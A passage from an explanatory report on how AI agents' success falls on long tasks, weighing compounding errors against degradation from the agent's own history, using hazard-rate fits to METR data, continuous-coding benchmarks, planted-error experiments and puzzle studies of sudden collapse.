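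Agents scored about 80% or more on separate milestones, but in continuous work the best of 15 model-harness combinations, Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenHands, scored 38.03%. The largest drop was on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

These scores are harmonic means of recall and precision, not success rates. Recall is the share of required new tests that the agent makes pass, and precision falls when the agent breaks tests that used to pass. A low value for either pulls the score down. An average milestone has 17 new tests and more than 6,000 existing ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 100 old ones has 100% recall but only 15% precision, which gives it a score of 26%. If those 100 tests stay broken, they can lower the score on later milestones too, so one bad edit may have a very large effect on the average.

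Deng and colleagues report that recall kept growing almost steadily as the work went on, while precision levelled off. The agents continued to add new features, which suggests that they could still program, but they failed to keep the old ones working. Recall was still lower in continuous work than in separate work. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved only about 56% in continuous work, and a score of 80% requires average recall of at least 67%.

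The milestones and their tests were the same in both conditions, but the agent's code, conversation and context window contents all differed, so the study can't show how much each contributed to the drop in scores. Earlier work sometimes helped. In the first half of a project, agents often needed fewer turns than when they did the same milestones separately, because they had already worked with the code, but late in the project they needed more. Because the scores give partial credit, multiplying them would not produce a predicted success rate, so the 80% and 38% can't be used directly in the formula for the horizon residual.

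### Code that becomes harder to extend

An agent's code can pass every test and still be difficult to build on. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 36 programming problems whose requirements grow over three to eight rounds, with 196 rounds in total. An agent might first write a program that searches Python files for a phrase, then add other programming languages, and later add searches by the structure of the code. It chooses its own design at the start and has to build on it in later rounds. Each round begins with a new conversation, so only the code carries over.

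The researchers tracked two measures of quality. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity in functions with many branches, weighted by their length. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' attempts and verbosity in 75.5%. In one attempt, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight rounds. Erosion also increased in 53% of 473 human-written projects, but more slowly. This comparison is loose because a single recorded change to a mature project may be much smaller than a round of new requirements.

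No agent in the study solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, passed all the tests for both new and earlier requirements in 14.8% of rounds, and all the tests for new requirements in 28.1%. Newer models have scored only slightly higher. On the current results page for Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra scores 16.3% and 31.6%, respectively.

Success on the central requirements fell from 64.6% in the first round to 35.5% in the last. The worsening code may have contributed, but so may harder requirements. Agents never received a well-designed version of the earlier code, so the study can't separate the two. An experiment with prompts gives some reason to doubt that poor style was the main cause. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid common forms of bloat, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of rounds in which it passed every test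 also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The instruction may have distracted the model from correctness, so good structure may still help, but cleaner code by these measures was not enough to make later rounds succeed.

### Planted errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether having earlier mistakes in its history causes a model to make new ones. In their running-total task, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at the same later turn, such as turn 100.

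The length of the history and the difficulty of the next addition therefore stayed the same, and only the number of visible errors changed. A wrong total at turn 99 would normally make the total at turn 100 wrong too, so the researchers checked only whether the model updated the previous total correctly. If the history gave 50 where the true total was 40, and the next number was 7, then 57 counted as correct.

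The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text may continue a pattern of mistakes, much as it continues a pattern of correct examples.

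Larger models handled longer tasks better, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all released by 2025 and tested without reasoning, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but became less accurate as the researchers added errors to it. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, however, stayed about as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

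One possible reason is that training with rewards teaches a model to solve the task instead of continuing the text. Another is that the experiment removed the model's reasoning from previous turns, so the model started each addition fresh. The reasoning the researchers inspected did not refer to earlier answers. Prompting ordinary models to work step by step did not remove the effect, and asking models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results.

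The experiment shows trajectory-induced degradation in models that answer directly, on a task with no tools and no planning, but it doesn't show how common the problem is in real work. Sinha and colleagues also read notes on failed attempts at three agent benchmarks, and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. But an agent may repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to do, and a reader of the notes can't tell whether that or the agent's history was the cause.

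### Errors in the text and errors in the world

A newer experiment used an agent in a simulated household. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, interrupted Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, partway through tasks in ALFWorld, where an agent finds and moves objects by typing commands. They inserted turns in which a command had failed without changing anything in the household. As a control, they inserted the same number of neutral turns with the same number of tokens. The agent then continued from the same situation with the same number of actions left. When the researchers made the insertion a quarter of the way through the attempt, success changed as follows, in percentage points:

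| Turns inserted | Failed commands | Neutral text | Extra effect of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.8 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −1.9 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −2.6 |

With two or three turns, about two-thirds of the loss came from the extra text alone. Failed commands did additional harm, even though they had changed nothing the agent needed for the task. This effect is much smaller than the gap in ordinary attempts, where the agent succeeded 40.1% of the time when it made no invalid moves and 8.2% of the time when it made any. Much of that gap probably exists because harder tasks cause both failed commands and failed attempts.

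A record of a mistake can also be useful to an agent, so deleting it from the history can do harm. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied agents that had entered a wrong value in a planning task. They restored the same situation repeatedly, changed only the history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The agents got 66% of the remaining entries right when a note truthfully described the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when they saw a neutral note of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the history as if the agent had entered the correct value, the share fell from 50% to 44%. The rewritten history showed the agents the correct value but implied that they had already entered it.

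Current models therefore still respond to information about the environment in their histories, and a clean history can make things worse. Pakhomov and colleagues point out that earlier planted-error experiments had no environment whose state could differ from what the text described. In the shop's migration, deleting a failed edit from the conversation would remove a distraction but might also hide a broken file.

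Agents may sometimes learn from their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. Some errors are easier to fix than others, which would produce the same pattern without any learning. Still, these results count against the idea that every past mistake makes the next step harder.

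### Are inherited bugs just ordinary errors?

Defenders of the compounding view can reply that the results on continuous programming need not reflect a decline in the agent's programming ability. When an agent leaves out part of a fix and a later test fails because of the omission, one ordinary error has caused two failures.

ChainSWE supports this reply more than its main result suggests. An agent that fails to fix the first bug can't complete the chain, whatever happens with the second and third. Measuring success on whole chains therefore avoids counting one error several times. Averaged over the same models and settings, agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each bug from correct code, and in 17.0% when they worked on their own code.

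The 20.0% can serve as the prediction from separate stages, because it counts the chains in which the agent fixed every bug when it began each one from a correct starting point. The horizon residual is ln(20.0/17.0), or about 0.16, compared with 1.4 in the four-repair example. Agents completed 15% fewer chains than predicted, although they fixed 38% fewer individual bugs. Most of the loss on individual bugs must therefore have occurred in chains that had already gone wrong.

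The fall in success along the chain also looks much like compounding. If failing to fix one bug made every later bug in the chain impossible, GPT-5.5 would be expected to fix about 43% of second bugs and 33% of third bugs, based on its results from correct code. It actually fixed 40.5% and 28.2%. This check is rough, since it multiplies averages and agents sometimes fix a bug after failing an earlier one. But it shows that early failures blocking later fixes could account for most of the decline without any loss of skill.

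The reply is less successful against the experiments that changed an agent's history. In the planted-error task, visible errors made models less accurate even though the scoring ignored inherited mistakes in the total. In ALFWorld, the inserted commands lowered success even though they did not damage the environment. Under simple compounding, neither change should affect the next step. These results come from a small agent and from models that answered without reasoning, so they may be weak evidence about the best current agents. In the experiments with the stronger models GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, history also affected performance, but a truthful account of an error improved it.

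Inherited damage still matters under this reply. A company that wants as many bugs fixed as possible cares about the fall from 58.9% to 36.5%, even if it comes from ordinary errors spreading. Restarting the conversation would do little to help, but checking and repairing the code between bugs might help a great deal. The small residual also comes from chains of about three bugs, and amounts to only three chains in a hundred. Small omissions have more time to cause trouble on SWE-Milestone's much longer sequences.

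### Where the three views disagree

The three views lead to different expectations on four questions, one of which is whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. Under simple compounding it does, while trajectory-induced degradation would make it rise. If Peng and colleagues are right, researchers have to compare equally hard stages to tell which is happening.

Another question is whether success drops suddenly at some length. Wang, Bai and colleagues report breaking points in HORIZON, whereas compounding failures across stages should produce a smooth decline. A steep fall can't settle the question until researchers have calculated, from results on the separate stages, how steep a decline compounding alone would produce.

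The views also differ on whether larger context windows prevent failures. A larger window should help if agents fail because information no longer fits, but it doesn't repair bad code or make each edit more accurate. If old text distracts the agent, keeping more of it could make failures more likely.

The remaining question is whether stronger models and larger budgets remove the failures. If ordinary errors cause them, each reduction in the error rate should let agents complete longer tasks. Wang, Bai and colleagues expect that stronger models will not be enough without better planning and memory. In Peng and colleagues' view, a higher success rate would not settle the question, because a better model might make fewer mistakes on every stage and still lose just as much from doing the stages in sequence.

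## Whether the risk of failure stays constant

Researchers have looked in METR's results for signs that an agent's hazard rate changes during a task. The hazard rate is the agent's chance of failing in the next minute if it hasn't failed yet.

### A curve that lets risk change

The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long people or machines survive, adds a shape number, k, to the half-life model:

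success = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

where t is the task's length in human time and h is the 50% horizon. When k is 1, this is the half-life model, with its constant hazard rate. The hazard rate falls with length if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1.

An agent with a one-hour horizon and a k of 0.6 has about a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task, because 4^0.6 is about 2.3 and (1/2)^2.3 is about 0.20. The table compares agents with the same one-hour horizon but different values of k.

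| k | Change in hazard rate when length doubles | Success at 6 minutes | Success at 1 hour | Success at 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | −35% | 74% | 50% | 31% |
| 0.6 | −24% | 84% | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | none | 93% | 50% | 6% |
| 1.5 | +41% | 98% | 50% | 0.4% |

A lower k means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and a lower rate on shorter ones, so it is neither good nor bad in itself.

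### Signs of falling risk

In a January blog post, Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data to find out whether larger AI models become more robust the longer they work. The post is about Peto's paradox, which is that blue whales have a thousand times as many cells as people and live longer, but don't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals have evolved better ways of correcting errors.

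Every model had a k below 1. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Stronger models had lower hazard rates overall, but Hamilton found no clear link between k and a model's size. On this reading, agents have become less likely to fail in general, but their risk of failure still doesn't fall as sharply during a task as people's does. Hamilton cautioned that the data were limited, especially for early models that failed almost immediately.

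The Weibull curve fitted no better than METR's logistic curve. Each was the better fit for seven models, and an analysis of all the models together slightly favoured the logistic. In March, METR repeatedly left out a group of related tasks and predicted each model's success on them, and the two curves did about equally well. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same slope for every model, which suggests that many of the apparent differences between models in how fast success falls are noise. Small differences in k may be noise too.

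Hamilton's results persuaded Ord, who had proposed the half-life model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), Ord wrote that the fit alone would not have been decisive, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model, with most values around 0.6. Claude Opus 4.5 remained a puzzle because it had a long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon, which is what a low, human-like k would produce, yet its estimated k was close to those of other models.

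The choice of curve matters most for very reliable work. An agent with a one-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of 52 seconds if k is 1, but only three seconds if k is 0.6. Ord notes that when both curves are fitted to METR's data, the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible curve in advance, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

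More data of the same kind would not easily settle this. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates of about one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. The tasks would also have to be nearly faultless. Kwa points out in a note for METR that if broken or unfair tasks capped every model's success rate at 98%, the estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

Occasional failures on very easy tasks can also lower k. If an agent passes half of ten-hour tasks, a constant hazard rate predicts that it will pass 99.9% of one-minute tasks. If it actually passes 99% of them, perhaps because it sometimes submits its answer in the wrong format, a Weibull curve through both results has a k of 0.66. Then the risk is concentrated at one point in the attempt, but the agent doesn't become less likely to fail as it works through the hours of a long task.

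### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

METR's data can't show directly how risk changes during an attempt. They record whether an agent passed a one-hour task and whether it passed a different task that takes three hours, but not whether it was still on course an hour into the longer one. Treating the results as a survival curve assumes that a three-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for two more hours.

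Even if that is true, risk can seem to fall when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. The agent gets through each hour of an easy task 90% of the time and each hour of a hard task 30% of the time. The hazard rate stays constant within each kind of task.

| | First hour | Second hour | Third hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on easy tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |
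| Survival on hard tasks | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Share of easy tasks at the start of the hour | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Survival of the whole group | 60% | 75% | 84% |

The group's failure rate falls over time because most attempts at hard tasks fail early, which leaves mainly easy ones. The agent would pass 60% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks and 38% of three-hour tasks. A Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 gives almost the same figures (60%, 46% and 37%), although the true k for each task is 1.

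Risk can even rise within every task while it seems to fall across the group. In an equal mix of easy and hard tasks, the agent's chance of surviving each successive hour might drop from 95% to 90% and then 85% on the easy tasks, and from 30% to 20% and then 10% on the hard ones. The group's survival rate would still rise from 63% to 73% and then 80%. Zhao proved a general version of this. If every task has the same k but some are harder than others, a Weibull curve fitted across tasks gives only a lower bound on the k within them. A fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with falling, constant or rising risk. In one of Zhao's simulations, the risk was constant within each task, but the fitted k was 0.53.

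Ord had warned about such mixtures in a footnote to the original half-life paper. People's lower k may likewise reflect a greater variety of people and tasks rather than better recovery from mistakes.

If the online shop's tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones, a coding agent that has made no mistakes for two hours is probably working on an easier task. The manager can then expect it to have a better chance of getting through the next hour than it had at the start. But that would not be a reason to give the agent longer assignments, because a hard migration would be just as risky in its third hour as in its first.

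### How mixed the tasks are

METR's tasks do vary in this way. METR reports that GPT-5 always passed some tasks near its horizon and always failed others, so a two-hour horizon means something between always passing half of all two-hour tasks and having an even chance on each.

The same pattern appears across many models. Nguyen and Fithian examined sets of runs in which one model attempts the same task several times. If success depended only on the model and the task's length, and each run were independent, about 60% of these sets would be all passes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%.

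Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used item-response theory to estimate how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. Exam designers use this method to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Here the models are the students and the tasks are the questions. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as difficult as a typical task 4.7 times as long. A ten-minute task could therefore be as hard for AI as a typical 47-minute task.

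This variation in difficulty greatly affects estimates of reliability. Moss calculated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% chance of passing a 21-minute task of average difficulty. For a randomly chosen task, its chance was 80% only if the task took people less than a minute, because unusually hard tasks pull the average down. However, Moss treated the recorded human times as exact, so some of the variation in difficulty may be error in those times. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model that handled guessed times separately, and its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's.

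### Evidence from repeated runs

Repeated runs can help separate differences between tasks from changes in risk during a task. If the risk is constant and both lengths have the same mix of easy and hard tasks, passing a one-hour task twice should be as difficult as passing a two-hour task once. Both require two hours without failure, but the two-hour task has a second hour where the repeated runs have the first hour again.

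In the mixture with constant risk, the agent passes 45% of one-hour tasks twice in a row and 45% of two-hour tasks once. In the mixture with rising risk, it passes 50% of one-hour tasks twice in a row but only 46% of two-hour tasks once, because the second hour of a task is harder than the first. If risk fell during a task, the agent would pass a larger share of two-hour tasks once than of one-hour tasks twice in a row.

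Zhao used this reasoning to analyse METR's records and found no sign of falling risk, and for some of the strongest models the results pointed to rising risk. On METR's original suite, making tasks about 24% longer (95% confidence interval 9% to 45%) reduced GPT-5's success rate as much as requiring it to pass the same task twice. Under constant risk, the tasks would have to be 100% longer to have that effect. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's calculations, in which the 50% horizon for passing four runs in a row is on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Constant risk would make it four times shorter.

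Runs that start together may fail together for a reason unrelated to the task, such as a server fault. Their results would then match more often than they should, which would make risk seem to rise. Zhao therefore repeated the comparison using only runs from separate batches. On the original suite, the confidence intervals still excluded constant risk for all five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes. On the expanded suite of January 2026, ten models had horizons that long, but only five had enough suitable runs. The intervals excluded constant risk for three of those five.

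The evidence is weaker when the analysis leaves out tasks whose length METR's researchers estimated and keeps only those that people were timed completing. Using all pairs of runs on the timed tasks, Zhao could exclude constant risk for three of the five strong models on the original suite and none of the ten on the expanded one. This may be partly because fewer tasks make the intervals wider. But the central estimates for the expanded suite also moved closer to constant risk, so the apparent rise depends partly on which tasks and times the analysis includes.

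Zhao's method also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as easy as a whole one-hour task, which may well be wrong. A two-hour change to the shop's software may involve more code, and less familiar code, from the first minute. Each minute would then be riskier than in a one-hour change, even if the risk stayed constant throughout the attempt. The method would show a rising hazard rate even though the longer task was simply harder from the start.

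METR's data can't be used to test this assumption, because each task has only one length. Zhao proved that if pass-or-fail results at the end of tasks are compatible with the assumption, no statistical method can detect from those results alone that it is false. Zhao could check the assumption in the arithmetic experiment with Qwen3-8B, and it was false there, because the model did worse on the same first steps when they belonged to a longer task. *The Declining Hazard Reported for AI Agents Is a Pooling Artefact*, an anonymous paper that Zhao cites, also used repeated runs and found values of k above 1 after correcting for differences between tasks, but it relies on a similar assumption.

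### Human minutes and difficulty for AI

A hazard rate per human minute is also hard to interpret if some human minutes add much more difficulty for AI than others. In their October 2026 analysis, Nguyen and Fithian, like Moss, used item-response theory to estimate the difficulty of each of METR's tasks for AI. But they related difficulty to human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, rather than assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time human time doubles.

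Difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, so a model that passes half of two-minute tasks should pass nearly half of 30-minute tasks. The half-life model instead predicts a success rate of 0.003% on the longer tasks, and a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 predicts 3%. Risk during an attempt could explain the results only if the hazard rate fell almost to zero after two minutes and rose again after 30. More plausibly, the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to its difficulty in this range.

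The more flexible curves also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's best logistic method on all 12 of the researchers' measures. Most of the improvement came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which lie in or near the flat region. For the strongest models, the flexible and logistic curves were almost the same, so the flat region doesn't explain the signs of rising risk in those models. It still shows that one value of k can average over very different relationships between time and difficulty.

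### What timed tasks can say about a structural shift

These results don't settle whether trajectory-induced degradation occurs. A mixture of tasks could produce the low values of k in Hamilton's analysis, so they don't show that agents become steadier as they work. The repeated runs give some evidence that success on a given kind of task falls faster with length than it would if the risk of failure were constant. Earlier actions may make later steps harder, or longer tasks may contain harder steps to begin with. To tell which, Peng and colleagues would want to compare the same stages with and without the earlier history, but METR's data don't allow this.

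A sudden drop is hard to confirm because few tasks have similar lengths. In METR's original results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours and none that take two to four, as shash42 (2025) notes in *How to game the METR plot*. However, the longer group had only six tasks. Constant risk would predict a success rate of 36% after a doubling in length, and at that rate an agent would fail all six about 7% of the time if the tasks were independent. Most of the six were also cybersecurity contests, so the subject may have mattered more than the length. shash42 suspects that AI companies were cautious about cybersecurity because of its dangerous uses.

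The smooth decline in success on METR's other tasks doesn't rule out a drop beyond the expanded suite's 30-hour limit either. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship between human time and difficulty would stay the same for longer tasks. It could become flat again or much steeper.

Pass/fail results alone aren't enough to work out the mix of failures. An agent that risks misunderstanding the request at the start, and then has a constant risk of making a wrong edit, has a falling hazard rate and a mix of failures that changes as tasks get longer. Another agent could make the same kinds of mistake in the same proportions at every length and still produce the same k on a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Telling these agents apart would require finding out why each attempt failed.

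## Whether success drops suddenly

METR's suites have too few tasks of similar length to show whether success collapses at a particular point. Artificial tasks are better suited, because researchers can add a few steps at a time, keep the kind of work the same and check every answer exactly. Several studies of such tasks report sudden drops. Some of these may only reflect how the researchers spaced the lengths they tested, but at least one is too steep for spacing to explain.

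### How spacing can create a cliff

Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and one error fails the task. The risk never changes, so this is plain compounding. A researcher who doubles the length each time would get these results:

| Steps | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 90% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% | 4% |

On a chart with the six lengths at equal distances, this looks like a cliff. Success holds up fairly well at first and then falls by more than 20 points twice in a row. With evenly spaced lengths, the same agent appears to decline steadily:

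| Steps | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 60% | 36% | 21% | 13% | 8% | 5% |

Here the first ten steps cost the most, and every further ten cost fewer points than the ten before.

The same patterns appear at any constant error rate, so they can be used to test a reported drop. If the lengths are evenly spaced, compounding errors can't produce a flat stretch followed by a steep fall. If each length is double the last, a success rate of s should fall to s², and the loss, s − s², is never more than 25 percentage points. Mixing easy and hard tasks makes the loss smaller. A larger drop needs another explanation, such as harder steps in the longer tasks, damage from earlier steps or a limit on the length of an attempt.

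HORIZON's extension levels are evenly spaced but need not add equal amounts of work, since Wang, Bai and colleagues require only that each level take more actions than the last. Success in most domains holds up before it drops, which appears to fail the first test, but compounding would produce the same curve if the number of actions grew quickly enough. This explanation is less likely for the web tasks, where each level adds one more separate job to the request, unless the added jobs happened to be longer or harder.

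The paper also leaves unclear which tasks each point on the curves covers. The text says each level includes all the tasks from the level below plus longer ones, but the chart's caption describes averages over tasks of the same level. If the averages include the easier tasks, the true drops are steeper than the curves show. Success on the robot tasks falls by the most points at the first extension and by fewer after that, as it would if errors compounded, although the first drop is very large. HORIZON's curves suggest a sudden drop, but they can't establish one without the number of actions at each level. The paper's introduction partly attributes the collapse to small errors compounding.

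Puzzles with adjustable difficulty raise the same problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found that on most of its puzzles, models did well at the two lowest levels of complexity, made partial mistakes at the next two and usually failed from the fifth level up. At the middle levels, a model might state a rule correctly and then break it, or lose track of the current position. But the number of steps need not rise in proportion to the level of complexity. In the Towers of Hanoi, each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would therefore solve the puzzle 97% of the time with five discs, 77% with eight, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Its success rate would seem to collapse at a threshold when plotted against the number of discs, even though its error rate per move stayed the same.

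The doubling test also depends on knowing how much longer the tasks are. In *Beyond pass@1*, Mistral Nemo completed 53.5% of short tasks but only 12.1% of medium ones. The paper assumes that medium tasks are twice as long, so compounding would predict 28.6%. But the short tasks take people less than five minutes and the medium ones take 5 to 30. If the medium tasks needed 3.4 times as many steps, compounding would explain the whole drop. Across all ten models, success fell from about 76% to about 60%, close to the 58% that compounding predicts for a doubling.

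### Four tasks and nine models

Shubhra Mittal, an engineer at Microsoft, controlled the number of steps directly in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, a September 2026 study of 10,664 trajectories. Mittal tested nine models released in 2024 and 2025, all well behind current ones. Six were open models with 1.2 to 671 billion parameters, and three were small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

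Each model attempted four kinds of task:

- In the ledger task, it keeps several account balances up to date and reports one of them.
- In the reference task, it follows one variable through a series of assignments, among distracting ones, and gives its final value.
- In the cipher task, it applies a series of edits to a short piece of text.
- In the tool-use task, it follows a hidden chain for a set number of links. It has to inspect each point in the chain to find out where the next one is, so it can't plan the route in advance.

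Task lengths doubled repeatedly from 2 steps to 32, but the tool-use task stopped at 16 because the money for model calls ran out. For each combination of model and task, Mittal tested how well a geometric curve (p^n), a threshold and a straight line fitted the success rates. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations. In the other eight, success followed a threshold, where strong models stayed almost perfect up to some length and then their success rate dropped.

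This supports compounding as the usual pattern, but only roughly. The comparison only shows which of three shapes fits best, and even that one may fit badly. With so few task lengths, the data can't show whether a fall between 8 and 16 steps was sudden or gradual.

The tool-use results fit the geometric law poorly. Seven of the nine models completed every two-step task, and none completed more than a third of the 16-step tasks. The table gives the results for four of them and the 16-step success rate that compounding predicts from the eight-step rate.

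| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps, predicted | 16 steps, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 67% | 45% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 45% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 4% | 7% |

Qwen2.5-72B's success rate fell 74 percentage points in a single doubling of the number of steps, about three times the largest drop that compounding errors could cause. GPT-4o-mini's fell even more between four and eight steps, though its later results match what compounding predicts. DeepSeek-V3's results were closer to a compounding curve.

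All the percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 15 attempts. With so few attempts, Qwen2.5-72B's true success rate at eight steps could plausibly be as low as 62%. Compounding would then predict 39% at 16 steps, and a result of 13% or lower would still occur only about 3% of the time. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this model's drop, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Some other results are odd. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 7% at four steps to 13% at eight and 33% at 16, but it shouldn't rise if extra steps only add risk.

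The steps in the chain are all alike, so harder steps are not an obvious cause of the drops. Agents may have lost count of the links they had followed. Across the whole study, 21% of trajectories also contained a badly formatted reply that the harness couldn't read as a valid action, and such replies became more common on longer tasks.

Mittal's accuracy figures can't show whether the risk of error rises during a run. Mittal concludes that it does, because average accuracy per step on long tasks fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last third. But agents rarely recovered from a mistake. If a step counts as wrong whenever the agent is still working from an earlier wrong value, average accuracy will fall even when the risk of a new mistake is constant. If every run had the same constant risk and no agent ever recovered, the average would fall much further, from 0.58 in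 the first third to about 0.05 in the last. The actual fall was smaller, probably because the data mixed models and tasks, some of which rarely produced errors while others went wrong almost at once.

The study's forecasts for other benchmarks have a similar problem. Mittal gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success on tasks of eight steps and 24% on tasks of a hundred. But 0.61 to the power of eight is 2%, and to the power of a hundred is practically zero. Averaging separate projections for each model and task could produce the higher figures, since a few very reliable combinations would raise the average for long tasks. But the projections don't follow from the stated reliability and shouldn't be used to predict how an agent will do on a real benchmark.

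### A puzzle with more to keep track of

A longer task often gives an agent more to keep track of, as well as more steps. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tested whether having more to keep track of causes a sudden collapse. They compare the collapse to the boiling of water, which changes little as it warms from 90°C to 99°C and then boils.

In their puzzle, the agent moves objects between rooms and containers to complete a series of subgoals. The researchers control the puzzle's size and interdependence separately. Size is the number of rooms, containers and objects the agent has to keep track of, so a puzzle of size 10 has three rooms, three containers and four objects. Interdependence is the number of conditions that have to hold before the agent can complete each subgoal. For example, a container may have to be open and already have a certain object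 inside it.

At each step, the harness calls the model once to choose an action, once to rewrite the agent's record of where everything is, and once to judge whether the action was valid. This last call can't stop the action. Because the puzzle is a simulation, the researchers can compare the record with the true state after every action.

They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, on 16 combinations of size and interdependence, with 100 attempts at each.

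| Size | 1 condition | 2 conditions | 4 conditions | 6 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Before the main experiment, Song and Cai decided to count a difference between neighbouring sizes as a cliff only if a statistical test showed it was larger than 30 points. The fall from 100% to 0% easily met this standard. But each size in the grid is double the one before, so the grid alone doesn't show how quickly the collapse happens. The 30-point threshold is also only slightly higher than the drop that compounding can cause when a task doubles in length, which is up to 25 points.

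A later test at every size from 11 to 19, with one condition per subgoal, is much stronger evidence. Part of it is shown here:

| Size | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 78% | 52% | 1% | 2% | 6% | 0% |

These sizes are evenly spaced, and success stays at 100% before it collapses. Compounding can't produce that pattern if each extra item adds a similar amount of work. All 50 attempts at size 12 succeeded, so the true success rate there was very probably above 94%. For compounding to lower it from 94% to 1%, a size-15 puzzle would have to be about 70 times as long as a size-12 puzzle. Adding three rooms, containers or objects is unlikely to lengthen it that much.

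Song and Cai also looked at what went wrong first. They scored the agent's record of the state by dividing the number of facts it shared with the true state by the number of distinct facts in the two combined. If ten facts are true and the agent lists eight of them plus two false ones, the score is 8/12, or 67%. They counted the state as lost when the average score over five steps fell below 50%. In failed attempts where the agent both lost the state and took an invalid action, it typically lost the state two steps before its first invalid action, and the invalid action never came first.

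This order suggests that the agent chose bad actions because it was wrong about where things were. But the order was found in a reanalysis, after the data contradicted the researchers' original prediction that the two breakdowns would happen together. A coding agent might make the same kind of mistake if its notes on a migration listed columns it had since renamed. Each edit could make sense given the notes and still break the shop's software.

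### How far the puzzle results reach

Song and Cai chose this puzzle from three candidates, partly because it showed large drops. In trials with ten attempts per setting, they varied interdependence and required success to fall steadily for two models, with a largest drop of at least 20 points for each. They rejected a navigation task because success rose and then fell for one model and did the reverse for the other. They also rejected a task with chains of tool calls, where GPT-4o-mini's success didn't change. Song and Cai set the selection rule in advance, and it concerned interdependence, while the main sudden drop comes from size. The rule therefore doesn't account for that drop, but the two rejected tasks give little reason to expect a similar one in every task.

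Every attempt in the main experiment also had a limit of 40 steps. If the larger puzzles needed more than that, the limit would explain the collapse. Song and Cai tried other limits on puzzles of size 10 with six conditions per subgoal. The agent solved 3 of 25 with a limit of 40 steps, 3 of 47 with 55, and 8 of 25 with 80. Success rates at the standard settings also varied widely, from 8% to 40% across four small batches. The 40-step limit may have prevented some successes on these puzzles, but the results are too noisy to tell.

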